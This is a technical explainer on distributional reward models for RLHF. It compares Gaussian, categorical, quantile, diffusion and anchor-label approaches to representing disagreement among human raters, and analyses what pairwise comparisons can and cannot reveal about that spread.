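The comparisons across the 0.8 boundary probably explain this success. A number above 0.8 beats every number below 0.8 exactly half the time, whether the opponent is 0.1 or 0.7. Between two numbers below 0.8, the larger always wins, so their distributions have to be narrow and clearly separated. A normal distribution can win about half the time against all of them only if it is wide compared with the distances between them. If the pairs are random, four fifths of a high number's opponents are below 0.8, so these comparisons outnumber those between two high numbers.

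The same argument suggests that the fitted spread may be wrong. A normal distribution with the true mean and standard deviation for 0.90 would beat 0.1 about 81 percent of the time and 0.7 about 59 percent of the time, but both rates should be 50 percent. A wider distribution would fit these comparisons better. The experiment therefore supports using the spread to find where hidden context matters, but it is weaker evidence that the model can measure how much it matters. The experiment also had only one input and a sharp boundary, whereas a language model has to recognize contested answers from their text.

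### Learning from ties and strong preferences

Zhang and colleagues designed a different way to train a mean-and-variance model, which also learns from ties and from whether a preference was slight or significant. Their method first gives the difference between the two scores a normal distribution:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

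It then divides this distribution into ranges, one for each label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 is a significant preference for A. The corresponding negative ranges are preferences for B. These ranges match how Zhang and colleagues converted HelpSteer2 ratings into preferences, where a difference of one point is slight and two or more points are significant.

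The table shows the predicted labels for three pairs, with the correlation $\rho$ set to zero. In the first pair, the answers differ only by a comma, and the difference between their scores has an assumed spread of 0.3. The second pair consists of the divisive answer, which gets ratings of 4 and 0, and the dull answer, which everyone rates 2. The third is the running example.

| Label | Comma | Divisive and dull | A and B |
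|---|---|---|---|
| First answer significantly better | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| First answer slightly better | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Tie | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Second answer slightly better | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Second answer significantly better | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

The Gaussian loss predicts 50 percent for both of the first two pairs and gives no gradient on their spreads. With five options, raters label the two pairs completely differently, so the model can learn about the spread from ties and strong preferences even when the means are equal. The fixed cuts between labels also fix the scale's unit, since doubling every mean and standard deviation would now produce fewer ties. The fit is still rough, because all the raters in the divisive pair have a strong preference, while the normal distribution predicts that fewer than half do.

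The correlation is meant to account for the same rater giving similar scores to similar answers. Zhang and colleagues set $\rho$ to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant $\eta$ of 0, 0.5 or 1, whichever worked best on development data. Suppose two answers have the same mean and a standard deviation of 1.0 each. The model predicts that 28 percent of raters will call a tie if the correlation is 0, and 74 percent if it is 0.9. The model can therefore predict frequent ties between two contested answers while keeping both distributions wide.

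Ties are a crude measure of correlation, though. Nearly everyone prefers the better of the two political essays, so there are few ties and the method sets the correlation close to zero, even though opinions of the essays rise and fall together. The method also needs the raters' labels to set $\rho$, so it can't set $\rho$ for a new pair. After training, Zhang and colleagues use only the predicted means and variances.

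The method matches the whole distribution of labels. If two of four raters slightly prefer A, one calls a tie and one significantly prefers B, the target is 50, 25 and 25 percent on those labels. The penalty is the KL divergence between the target and the predicted probabilities. A lone strong objection therefore still affects training, whereas using only the majority label would discard it. Before computing the penalty, Zhang and colleagues add 0.05 to each of the five predicted probabilities and rescale them to add up to one. No label can then have a probability below 4 percent, which limits how much one odd vote can add to the penalty.

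They also replaced $\Phi$ with the logistic function because it made training more stable, probably because its heavier tails produce smaller gradients when a comparison strongly contradicts the model's prediction. This somewhat changes how the predicted means and variances translate into probabilities. The same distributions for A and B would now give A a 62 percent chance of being preferred instead of 69 percent.

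The KL-trained model picked the answer that raters preferred 66.4 percent of the time on MultiPref and 68.4 percent on HelpSteer2, about the same as the best Bradley-Terry models. The version with independent draws and the Gaussian loss did so 53.3 and 57.4 percent of the time, and was worse at finding contested pairs. Because Zhang and colleagues changed the labels, the correlation and the loss together, this comparison doesn't show how much each change helped.

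It also probably makes the original loss look worse than it is. On HH-RLHF, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that their mean-and-variance model identified the more helpful answer 68.4 percent of the time, against 68.2 percent for an ordinary reward model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* reports similar results for the two kinds of model when trained on MultiPref, with the Gaussian model ahead by 1.5 percentage points on RewardBench and behind by 1.6 on PPE-P. Training settings may account for part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate about 17 times as high as the starting rate of Siththaranjan and colleagues, and a loss whose gradients grow with every surprising judgment could be especially sensitive to the learning rate.

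## How can a model represent opinions that split into camps?

A normal distribution has a single peak, so a mean-and-variance model can show that raters differ about an answer but not that they form two camps. For the divisive answer, which half the raters score 4 and half score 0, the normal distribution with the same mean and variance puts 38 percent of its probability between 1 and 3, where there are no ratings. It puts another 32 percent outside the 0-to-4 scale, and its 0.01-quantile is −2.65.

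A normal distribution is also symmetric, so it can't show whether a minority loves an answer or hates it. Suppose two of ten raters give an answer a 0, four give it a 2 and four give it a 3. A second answer gets two 4s, four 2s and four 1s. Both have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.1, so the same normal distribution represents both. Yet the 0.1-quantile is 0 for the first answer and 1 for the second.

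### A probability for each score

The simplest alternative is a categorical model, which outputs a probability for each value on a fixed list of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one on comparisons alongside their mean-and-variance model. They chose $n$ evenly spaced scores, $u_1$ to $u_n$, and used this penalty when a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$:

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p(u_i \mid a)\,p(u_j \mid b)\,w_{ij}$$

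The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i$ is higher than $u_j$, one half if they are equal, and 0 if $u_i$ is lower. The double sum adds up the probabilities of every combination of scores in which $a$ beats $b$, plus half the probability of each tie. For example, suppose the divisive answer is compared with one that half the raters give a 2 and half give a 4. Of the four equally likely combinations, the divisive answer wins one (4 against 2), ties one (4 against 4) and loses two, so the model predicts that it wins 37.5 percent of the time.

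If half of raters give an answer a 0 and the other half give it a 4, it wins half the time against an answer that everyone gives a 1, and also half the time against one that everyone gives a 3. A categorical model reproduces both results by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 4. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation (both 2) predicts that the divisive answer wins 69 percent of the time against the 1 and 31 percent against the 3.

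The categorical model still draws the two scores independently, so it still gets comparisons between two contested answers wrong when the same raters like both. Its penalty also depends only on which score is higher, so replacing the scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100 would not change training on comparisons, but it would change the standard deviations computed from the result. Although the categorical model is more flexible than the mean-and-variance model, it was less accurate on HH-RLHF, where it picked the more helpful answer 66.2 percent of the time, about two percentage points less often.

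### Using the digits a language model already knows

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses the digits 1 to 9 from the language model's own vocabulary as its categories. The model takes the prompt, the answer and some grading instructions as input and assigns a probability to every possible next word or symbol. The method keeps only the digits' probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. It needs no new output layer, and the model already represents some of the difference in meaning between a 9 and a 2. The final score is the average of the digits, weighted by their probabilities.

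Training uses the same kind of double sum, except that ties count as zero instead of one half. The paper proves that each comparison then pushes the winner's distribution toward 9 and the loser's toward 1. For example, if a little of the winner's probability moves from 5 to 6, cases in which the loser has a 5 change from ties to wins, and every other case counts the same as before. The predicted chance of winning can therefore only rise or stay the same.

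Giving no credit for ties can widen the predicted distributions. Suppose two answers differ only in a comma and raters choose between them at random. A network will give such similar texts nearly identical distributions. If both distributions put everything on 5, the model predicts that neither answer ever wins, and any choice by a rater adds an infinite penalty. The best shared distribution is flat, with 11 percent on each digit, which gives each answer a 44 percent chance of winning. If ties counted as one half, every shared distribution would predict 50 percent, and the flat one would have no advantage. With this loss, a wide distribution can therefore mean that raters found two answers equally good, even if nobody felt strongly about either.

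The paper also adds a second kind of label, which marks an answer as good, normal or bad. Training then concentrates the answer's probability on scores of 7 to 9 if it is good, 4 to 6 if it is normal and 1 to 3 if it is bad, so that the score shows how good the answer is as well as how it compares with another. In a test on 200 answers chosen by experts, the 100 excellent ones mostly scored in the top range and the 100 poor ones in the bottom range. But a single quality label can't describe two camps. If an annotator marks the divisive answer as normal, training pulls its probability toward the middle scores, which no rater would give it. The paper argues that its distributions can represent disagreement because they can have several peaks, but its main experiments measure accuracy and calibration against quality labels, not how well the peaks match groups of raters.

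### Learning from several ratings of one answer

Ratings directly show when opinions split into two camps. Zhang and colleagues used the individual helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 to train a model that predicts a probability for each rating from 1 to 5. If two of four raters give an answer a 1 and the other two give it a 5, the target is 50 percent on each of those ratings and zero on the rest. The training penalty is the KL divergence between the target and the prediction. The penalty is 0.22 for a prediction with 40 percent on each end, and 2.30 for one with 5 percent on each end and the rest in between. The method doesn't compare answers, so it needs no assumption about how one rater's opinions of two answers are related.

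Zhang and colleagues find contested answers by multiplying the predicted probability of a rating of 1 by that of a 5. The product is 0.25 for an even split between the two and zero if everyone gives a 3. It is also zero if half the raters give a 2 and half give a 4, so it can only detect camps at the ends of the scale.

The KL penalty also ignores the order of the ratings. If everyone gives an answer a 5, a model that puts 60 percent on 5 and 40 percent on 4 gets the same penalty as one that puts 60 percent on 5 and 40 percent on 1. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem. It uses an optimal transport loss, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn the predicted distribution into the target.

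Their model has six categories, which combine three levels of helpfulness with harmless or harmful. Each category has a value, from 1 for helpful and harmless to −3 for unhelpful and harmful. Suppose 90 percent of people choose the best category and 10 percent choose the next one, with a value of 0.5. If the model wrongly puts that 10 percent on "unhelpful but harmless", with a value of −1, the loss is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. If it puts the 10 percent on the worst category, the loss is 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. The usual classification loss is the same for both mistakes.

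However, "unhelpful but harmless" and "helpful but harmful" both have a value of −1, so moving probability between them doesn't change the loss. If half the raters consider an answer useless and the other half consider it useful but dangerous, the loss is the same whether the model predicts that split or predicts that everyone considers the answer useless. Li and colleagues also had no data from a real crowd, so they used judgments from a commercial language model playing different personas.

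### Quantile regression

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) represents a distribution by its quantiles instead of by probabilities on fixed scores. The model predicts 19 quantiles, at levels from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

Each quantile has its own asymmetric penalty. For the $\tau$-quantile, a prediction $q$ and an actual rating $y$ add

$$\tau\,(y-q) \ \text{ if } y \ge q, \qquad (1-\tau)\,(q-y) \ \text{ if } y < q$$

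For the 0.1-quantile, the penalty for predicting one point too high is nine times the penalty for predicting one point too low. Training therefore lowers the prediction until only about a tenth of the ratings are below it. The table shows the total penalty for the divisive answer, which has five ratings of 0 and five of 4.

| Quantile | Predict 0 | Predict 2 | Predict 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 10 | 18 |
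| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 10 | 2 |

The best prediction is 0 for the 0.1-quantile and 4 for the 0.9-quantile, while every prediction from 0 to 4 is equally good for the median. With 19 quantiles, the lowest nine would be 0 and the highest nine would be 4. Two camps appear as a jump in the list of quantiles, and no one has to specify in advance where the camps are.

Dorka built the model in two stages on top of an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters. The existing model's weights stayed frozen and served only to turn each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. In the first stage, Dorka fitted linear formulas that predict quantiles from these numbers. There are 361 formulas, one for each of 19 quantiles of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and code readability. Because each formula is fitted separately, an answer's predicted 0.3-quantile for an attribute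 can be lower than its 0.2-quantile. Wang and colleagues list this problem, known as quantile crossing, among the drawbacks of the design.

The second stage combines the attributes. A small neural network, the gating network, takes only the prompt as input and gives each attribute a weight, with the weights adding up to one. It might give more weight to readability for a question about code, and more to safety for a question about drugs. Dorka trained the gating network on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry penalty, using the mean of the combined distribution as the score. Dorka left training on several conflicting labels for the same answer to future work.

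### Why adding quantiles can erase the camps

To combine the attributes, Dorka multiplies each attribute's quantile by the attribute's weight $g_m$ and adds up the results:

$$Q(\tau) = \sum_m g_m\, Q_m(\tau)$$

The result is a weighted average of the attributes' quantiles, although Dorka calls it a mixture distribution. Suppose an answer is certainly helpful, with a score of 1, and certainly not harmless, with a score of 0, and each attribute has a weight of one half. Every helpfulness quantile is 1 and every harmlessness quantile is 0, so every combined quantile is 0.5. The model therefore outputs a single peak at 0.5 with no spread, whereas a true mixture would put half the probability at 0 and half at 1.

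A true mixture would average the probabilities instead of the quantiles. It would put half its probability on 1 and half on 0, so the lower quantiles would be 0 and the upper ones 1. This is the correct distribution if half the raters care only about helpfulness and half only about harmlessness, which resembles how raters judged HH-RLHF. The difference matters to anyone using the low end of the distribution, where the 0.05-quantile is 0.5 with Dorka's formula and 0 with the mixture.

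However, the single peak that comes from adding quantiles is right if every rater gives both attributes equal importance, because every rater will then give this answer 0.5. The weights in that case describe how much each person cares about an attribute, whereas in a mixture they describe how many people judge by it. Even when the weights have that meaning, adding quantiles assumes that the raters who score an answer low on one attribute also score it low on the others. Suppose half the raters find an answer helpful but harmful, and the other half find it unhelpful but harmless. Everyone's total is 0.5, but each attribute has two peaks, at 0 and 1. Adding their quantiles gives two peaks as well, so the formula can also create camps that don't exist.

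Training can't correct either error, because the gating network learns only from means and the mean is 0.5 in all these cases. The combined distribution can have two peaks whenever an attribute has two peaks of its own, but the formula can't turn a conflict between attributes into disagreement among raters.

### Diffusion reward models

Diffusion models are best known for generating images, which they do by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Wang and colleagues use the same process to generate scores.

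A frozen reward model called FsfairX first turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, as in Dorka's method. A small network with about 12 million parameters then learns to remove noise from scores. In training, it receives a real score $r_0$ mixed with random noise $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution:

$$r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; r_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ determines how much of the original score is left at step $t$, and it falls from close to 1 at the first step to close to 0 at the last. The network takes the noisy score, the step and the information about the text, and is trained to predict the noise with the smallest squared error.

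To score a new answer, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which produces one sample. Wang and colleagues draw 32 samples for each answer, which together form a distribution that can have any number of peaks.

A network trained on squared error can reproduce both camps instead of their average because it removes noise gradually. Suppose half the scores of an answer are −1 and half are +1. When half of the original signal is left ($\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$), a noisy score of 0.5 has an 80 percent chance of having come from the +1 group. The network's best estimate of the original score is therefore 0.61, and removing some of the noise moves the sample toward +1. When there is less noise ($\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$), a noisy score of 0.5 almost certainly came from +1. Small differences in the initial noise grow in this way until each sample ends up near one camp or the other.

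One version of the model learned from 569,000 rated examples covering 19 attributes, although most examples had ratings for only a few. The network generates all 19 scores at once, and training ignores the missing ratings. Generating the scores together lets the model learn whether attributes rise and fall together, which separate quantiles can't show. When Wang and colleagues need a single number, they average the samples and then the attributes. This can hide a conflict between attributes, since a 1 for helpfulness and a 0 for harmlessness average to 0.5.

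The extra flexibility adds little computing time. Scoring an answer took 64 milliseconds, compared with 39 for FsfairX alone. Training the small network for both versions of the model took about an hour and a half in total on a single graphics processor, not counting the time to process the texts.

However, the samples don't quite follow the distribution the network has learned. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the text and once without it, and multiplies the difference by a guidance scale. A scale of 1 would leave the learned distribution unchanged. Wang and colleagues used 7, which exaggerates the text's influence, because it gave the best accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench v2 (65.6 percent, against 57.6 with a scale of 1). More denoising steps should follow the learned distribution more closely, but raising their number from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy to 49.4 percent.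 The best settings for choosing between answers are therefore not necessarily the best for describing how opinions are distributed. Still, the samples matched human ratings better than simple baselines did.

### Two peaks by construction

Wang and colleagues trained another version on 273,000 comparisons. Comparisons contain no scores to add noise to, so the researchers assigned +0.5 to the winner of each pair and −0.5 to the loser. The network learns to remove noise from these pseudo-scores, while an additional Bradley-Terry penalty pushes the winner's estimated score above the loser's.

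Consider what a perfect network would learn from the pseudo-scores alone. If answers like this one win a share $w$ of their comparisons, their pseudo-score is +0.5 in a share $w$ of cases and −0.5 in the rest. The best distribution therefore has two peaks, at +0.5 and −0.5, for every answer that neither always wins nor always loses. Its mean and standard deviation are

$$\mu = w - 0.5, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{w(1-w)}$$

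If a win scores 0.5 and a loss scores −0.5, an answer that wins 90 percent of its comparisons has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. An answer that wins half of them has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A divisive answer that half the raters love and a mediocre answer that everyone places exactly in the middle both fit this second case, so they get the same distribution with two peaks.

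The mean fully determines the spread, so the spread adds no information about the raters. If the opponents are a random selection of answers, $w$ is the Borda count, which an ordinary reward model already uses for its ranking. The divisive answer is distinctive because it wins about half the time against both good and bad opponents, but the pseudo-scores are the same whether the opponent was good or bad.

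Two peaks from the pairwise version are weak evidence of a split among raters, because the Bradley-Terry penalty doesn't reward the model for distinguishing two camps from general indifference. The penalty depends on the scores of both answers, so it can move the peaks, but it acts only on the difference between the two estimated scores, as in ordinary training. This argument doesn't apply to the version trained on ratings, which Wang and colleagues used when they checked their samples against repeated human ratings.

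### Benchmark accuracy

Wang and colleagues compared many reward models on five benchmarks, which test whether a model gives the best answer the highest score. The table shows the averages for some models with about 8 billion parameters. ArmoRM predicts one score for each of the same 19 attributes, and URM is a Gaussian model that predicts a mean and a variance.

| Model | Output | Average accuracy |
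|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | One score per attribute | 62.3 |
| Dorka's quantile model | 19 quantiles per attribute | 64.1 |
| FsfairX | Single score | 64.3 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 | Single score | 64.8 |
| Diffusion, trained on pairs | Samples | 65.8 |
| URM | Mean and variance | 66.1 |
| Diffusion, trained on ratings | Samples | 66.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Single score | 76.9 |

By far the best model outputs a single score, but the models learned from very different data, so this doesn't show that distributions hurt accuracy. Wang and colleagues note that they used only a few hundred thousand examples, while industrial reward models learn from tens of millions of carefully selected comparisons.

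The smaller differences are also hard to interpret. According to the notes Dorka published with the quantile model, it started from Skywork-Reward v0.2, not FsfairX, although Wang and colleagues present the diffusion, quantile and ArmoRM results as a comparison in which only the output part of the model differs. The quantile model scored 0.7 points below its starting model, and the diffusion model scored 1.9 points above its own.

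Much of the diffusion model's lead comes from one benchmark, RMB, where it scored 78.0 and ArmoRM scored 64.6. The RMB column is labelled pairwise accuracy, but five of its entries, including ArmoRM's, are identical to the RMB scores in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*. Those scores combine pairwise comparisons with the harder task of picking the best of several answers, on which the diffusion model averaged only 63.8. If its RMB score averaged the two tasks, its overall result would fall from 66.2 to about 65.

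Comparisons that change fewer things at once show small gains from predicting distributions. When *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaced its loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same language model, accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.1 points. On the original RewardBench, Dorka's first quantile model scored 91.2, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, which has a similar design but predicts a single score for each attribute.

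These results give little evidence about the quality of the spread, because the benchmarks use only the mean. In the running example, a benchmark would count A as the model's choice whether A's standard deviation was 1.0, 0.1 or 10. For the diffusion model, the spread lowers the score unless several samples are averaged. The version trained on ratings scored 56.5 percent on RewardBench v2 with one sample per answer and 65.6 percent with 32. When Wang and colleagues used this version to train a language model, that model did slightly better than one trained with FsfairX, but the reward was again the mean.

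A model whose spread is more useful for detecting disagreement can still be less accurate at picking the preferred answer. On HelpSteer2, the five-way classifier of Zhang and colleagues picked the preferred answer 65.9 percent of the time, compared with 68.3 percent for a Bradley-Terry model. Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on randomly chosen pairs, one contested and one on which raters agreed. The classifier ranked the contested pair as more contested 65 percent of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model did so 48 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

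## Can comparisons alone reveal the spread?

Comparisons only partly determine the spread. Even unlimited comparisons can't establish its scale, and with only two answers per prompt, they can't show which answer people disagree about.

### The same data on a different scale

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves the general form of the scale problem from earlier. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by a positive number $c$, and then adding a number $b$ to every mean, changes no preference probability:

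$$\frac{(c\mu_A + b) - (c\mu_B + b)}{\sqrt{c^2\sigma_A^2 + c^2\sigma_B^2}} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}$$

This does little harm within one prompt. In the running example, B still has the higher 0.01-quantile after any such change, although some other risk-averse scores depend on the scale. It causes problems when developers compare spreads across prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, notes that even Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only between answers that comparisons connect. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so no comparison connects an answer about tax law with a poem, and each prompt can have its own $b$ and $c$.

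Suppose every answer to one prompt has a standard deviation of 0.2, and every answer to another has a standard deviation of 2.0. If the gaps between the means are also ten times larger for the second prompt, the two prompts produce the same win rates. A trained network will still output spreads that seem to share a scale across prompts, because it applies the same weights to every prompt. But a developer who sorts a dataset by predicted spread to find the most contested answers is relying on how the network generalizes, because the votes don't determine that ranking.

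### Two answers per prompt

HH-RLHF has two answers for each prompt, as is usual. A prompt with two answers gives only one win rate, no matter how many raters vote. The table shows three explanations for a win rate of 69 percent.

| Explanation | Means of A and B | Standard deviations of A and B | 0.01-quantile of A | 0.01-quantile of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is contested | 1.0 and 0.5 | 1.0 and 0.2 | −1.33 | 0.03 |
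| B is contested | 1.0 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 1.0 | 0.53 | −1.83 |
| Both are equally contested | 0.69 and 0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | −1.63 | −2.33 |

If A is the contested answer, B scores higher at every quantile below about 0.27. If both are equally contested, A scores 0.69 higher at every quantile. A language model trained to maximize the 0.01-quantile would learn to prefer B under the first explanation and A under the other two. More votes on this pair would give a more precise estimate of the 69 percent, but all three explanations would still fit.

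### Counting the unknowns

More answers per prompt help, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of answers. A mean-and-variance model has two unknowns for each of $n$ answers, or $2n-2$ in total once the shift and the scale are fixed. Raters can supply at most $n(n-1)/2$ win rates.

| Answers to the prompt | Win rates | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
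| 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 8 | 28 | 14 |

Fewer than four answers to a prompt give too few win rates to determine every mean and spread, unless the model also learns from other prompts.

Comparisons among three answers can show which one is contested, even when the win rates don't determine the spreads exactly. Suppose raters also compare A and B with C, one of the mediocre answers from earlier, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A beats C 84 percent of the time, and B beats C 96 percent of the time. If we fix the means of A and C at 1.0 and 0, a range of solutions fits the three win rates. B's standard deviation can be anything from 0 to 0.27, and C's anything from 0 to 0.30. But A's must be between 0.98 and 1.02, so it is at least 3.7 times B's in every solution, and B always has the higher 0.01-quantile.

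That calculation assumes the win rates are known. If A's true win rate is 69 percent, four raters will split evenly or favor B 37 percent of the time, so the estimates for a single prompt would be very rough.

Having four or more answers, and so at least as many win rates as unknowns, doesn't guarantee a unique solution either. If ten answers all have the same mean, there are 45 win rates for 18 unknowns, yet every win rate is 50 percent whatever the spreads are.

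In practice, a reward model makes up for the missing comparisons by generalizing from similar answers to other prompts, which is only as good as the model's measure of similarity between texts. The simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues avoided this problem because any two of its numbers could be compared. Its success in finding the contested numbers is therefore little evidence that the method would work on data with two answers per prompt.

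### Correlated opinions and three-way choices

The count also assumes that opinions of different answers are independent. If they can be correlated, each pair of answers adds an unknown correlation as well as a win rate, so the unknowns always outnumber the win rates. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proved that with three or more answers, infinitely many combinations of means, spreads and correlations fit the same win rates, even after the shift and scale are fixed.

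They also proved that a small change to the question, asking raters to pick the best of three answers, helps reveal the spread. Suppose three answers have the same mean, one has a standard deviation of 1.0, the other two have 0.2, and opinions of them are independent. Every pairwise win rate is 50 percent. In a three-way choice, however, the answer with the larger spread is usually either the best or the worst, so raters pick it 46 percent of the time and each of the others 27 percent of the time. If all three had the same spread, raters would pick each a third of the time.

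Three-way choices determine the means, spreads and correlations only up to a normalization, which removes anything that raises or lowers the scores of all the answers together. If half the raters dislike every answer to a prompt about abortion because they object to the topic, their choices between those answers won't reveal that dislike, and detecting it requires having them judge an answer on its own.

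Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the idea by predicting a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. On synthetic data with equal means and strongly correlated tastes, a model trained on pairs was right 50 percent of the time, while a model trained on three-way choices was right 79 percent of the time. On ratings of films, jokes and sushi, three-way training beat pairwise training by 1 to 5 percentage points, but it beat a simple model without correlations by at most 2 points. Those datasets include many people's opinions of each item, which are not available for a new answer from a language model.

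### Raters who read carelessly

A win rate near 50 percent may also mean that raters weren't paying attention. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) writes the log-odds of a choice as

$$\log\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} = \beta_{AB}\,(v_A - v_B) + \eta_{AB}$$

Here $v$ is the value of an answer, $\beta$ is how attentive the raters were, and $\eta$ is a default lean toward one answer, unrelated to its value. A win rate of 69 percent corresponds to log-odds of 0.8. This fits a value gap of 0.8 with an attention of 1, or a gap of 1.6 with an attention of 0.5. It also fits no value gap and a default of 0.8, perhaps because hurried raters tend to pick the longer answer. The paper proves that any set of values can fit the data if the defaults are free to vary, so neither more comparisons nor a larger model will show which explanation is right.

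When raters are inattentive, win rates move closer to even, much as they do when the distribution of judgments is wide. A mean-and-variance model trained on long, tedious answers could therefore learn wide spreads for them even if careful readers would agree.

Information about the raters can help here. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number that depends on the rater's profile $x$:

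$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(x)\,(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If A scores 0.5 higher than B, a rater with $s = 1$ picks A 62 percent of the time, one with $s = 2$ picks it 73 percent of the time, and a contrarian with $s = -1$ picks it only 38 percent of the time. The scale is again undetermined, now because doubling every $s$ and halving every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues solve this by fixing in advance how much one known feature of the rater contributes to $s$.

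They then prove that, from a good enough starting point, training that alternates between the scores and the rater numbers approaches the true values. Each answer's estimated score is approximately normally distributed around its true score, with variance inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, which gives a confidence interval for each score. In simulations, the 95 percent intervals contained the true score 92 to 95 percent of the time, and they became about half as long when the number of comparisons grew from 200 to 600.

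Liu and colleagues applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM's 1,500 raters. Raters who said they were somewhat familiar with language models were more consistent than the baseline group, and those unsure whether they had used one were less consistent. For two film reviews with scores of 0.494 and 0.472, the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so either could be better. For two Bloody Mary recipes, it ran from 0.38 to 2.71, which favours the first.

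An interval like the one for the film reviews measures only epistemic uncertainty about a single score that is supposed to hold for everyone, not disagreement between raters. Apart from contrarians, who reverse every preference, raters in this model differ only in how consistently they choose. The model can't represent students who want to hear about the Pell Grant but otherwise share everyone else's tastes. The intervals also depend on the assumption that the score is a linear function of fixed features of the text, so they leave out any error from poor features.

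They can still help choose answers cautiously. Liu and colleagues chose the candidate with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimated score. They prove that the expected loss compared with the best candidate is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons, so four times the data halves the bound on the loss. In a test with 20 to 128 candidates per prompt, a separate reward model scored the cautiously chosen answers 0.7 to 2.2 percent higher on average. Across this and three other selection rules, the cautious version did better in 17 of 20 cases.

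### Two bars for every answer

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proposes to fix the scale with labels for single answers. These anchor labels record whether an answer passes a low bar, $\tau_1$, and whether it passes a high bar, $\tau_2$. If opinions of the answer are normally distributed, the share of opinions that pass bar $k$ is

$$q_k = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - \tau_k}{\sigma}\right)$$

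Let $z_k$ be the number for which $\Phi(z_k) = q_k$. The two bars then give two equations for two unknowns, with the solution

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

If the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84 percent of raters think answer A passes the low bar and 50 percent think it passes the high one, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$. The standard deviation is therefore $1/1 = 1.0$ and the mean is $0 + 1.0 \times 1 = 1.0$. For answer B, 99.4 percent think it passes the low bar and 0.6 percent think it passes the high one. This gives $z_1 = 2.5$ and $z_2 = -2.5$, so the standard deviation is $1/5 = 0.2$ and the mean is 0.5. A single bar wouldn't be enough to find the spread, because 84 percent of raters think an answer passes a bar at 0 whenever its mean equals its standard deviation.

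The bars are the same for every prompt, so spreads can also be compared between prompts. Since each label is about one answer, the formula doesn't depend on how a rater's opinions of two answers are related.

If the bars are very close together, the second label adds almost nothing to the first. If the low bar were at −3, only about 3 raters in 100,000 would fail A, a rate too low to measure with any realistic number of labels.

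The formula also depends on the ratings being normally distributed. The divisive answer has ratings of 0 and 4, so if the bars are at 1 and 3, half the raters pass it at each bar. Then $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both zero, and the formula divides by zero. A model trained on such labels would keep widening the distribution. It would correctly mark the answer as contested, but the size of the spread would be meaningless.

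In training, the two labels place each answer below both bars, between them, or above both. A's distribution gives these three groups probabilities of 16, 34 and 50 percent. The anchor penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability of the answer's labeled group. If both answers are labeled as between the bars, the penalty is 1.08 for A and 0.01 for B. The full training loss is the comparison penalty from the Gaussian model plus 0.1 times the anchor penalty.

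The paper proves that the estimated means and spreads approach the true ones as both kinds of data grow, at a rate set by the smaller of the two datasets. The rate also depends on $d$, the number of features that describe each text, and on how smoothly opinions vary with those features. With $d = 10$ and a moderate smoothness of 2, halving the error takes about 128 times as much data. Language models describe a text with thousands of features. Even the small model used by Liu and colleagues has 2,048, and halving the error would then take far more data than anyone could collect. The theorem shows that the data contain enough information to recover the spread in principle, but it can't be used to estimate how many labels a real reward model needs.

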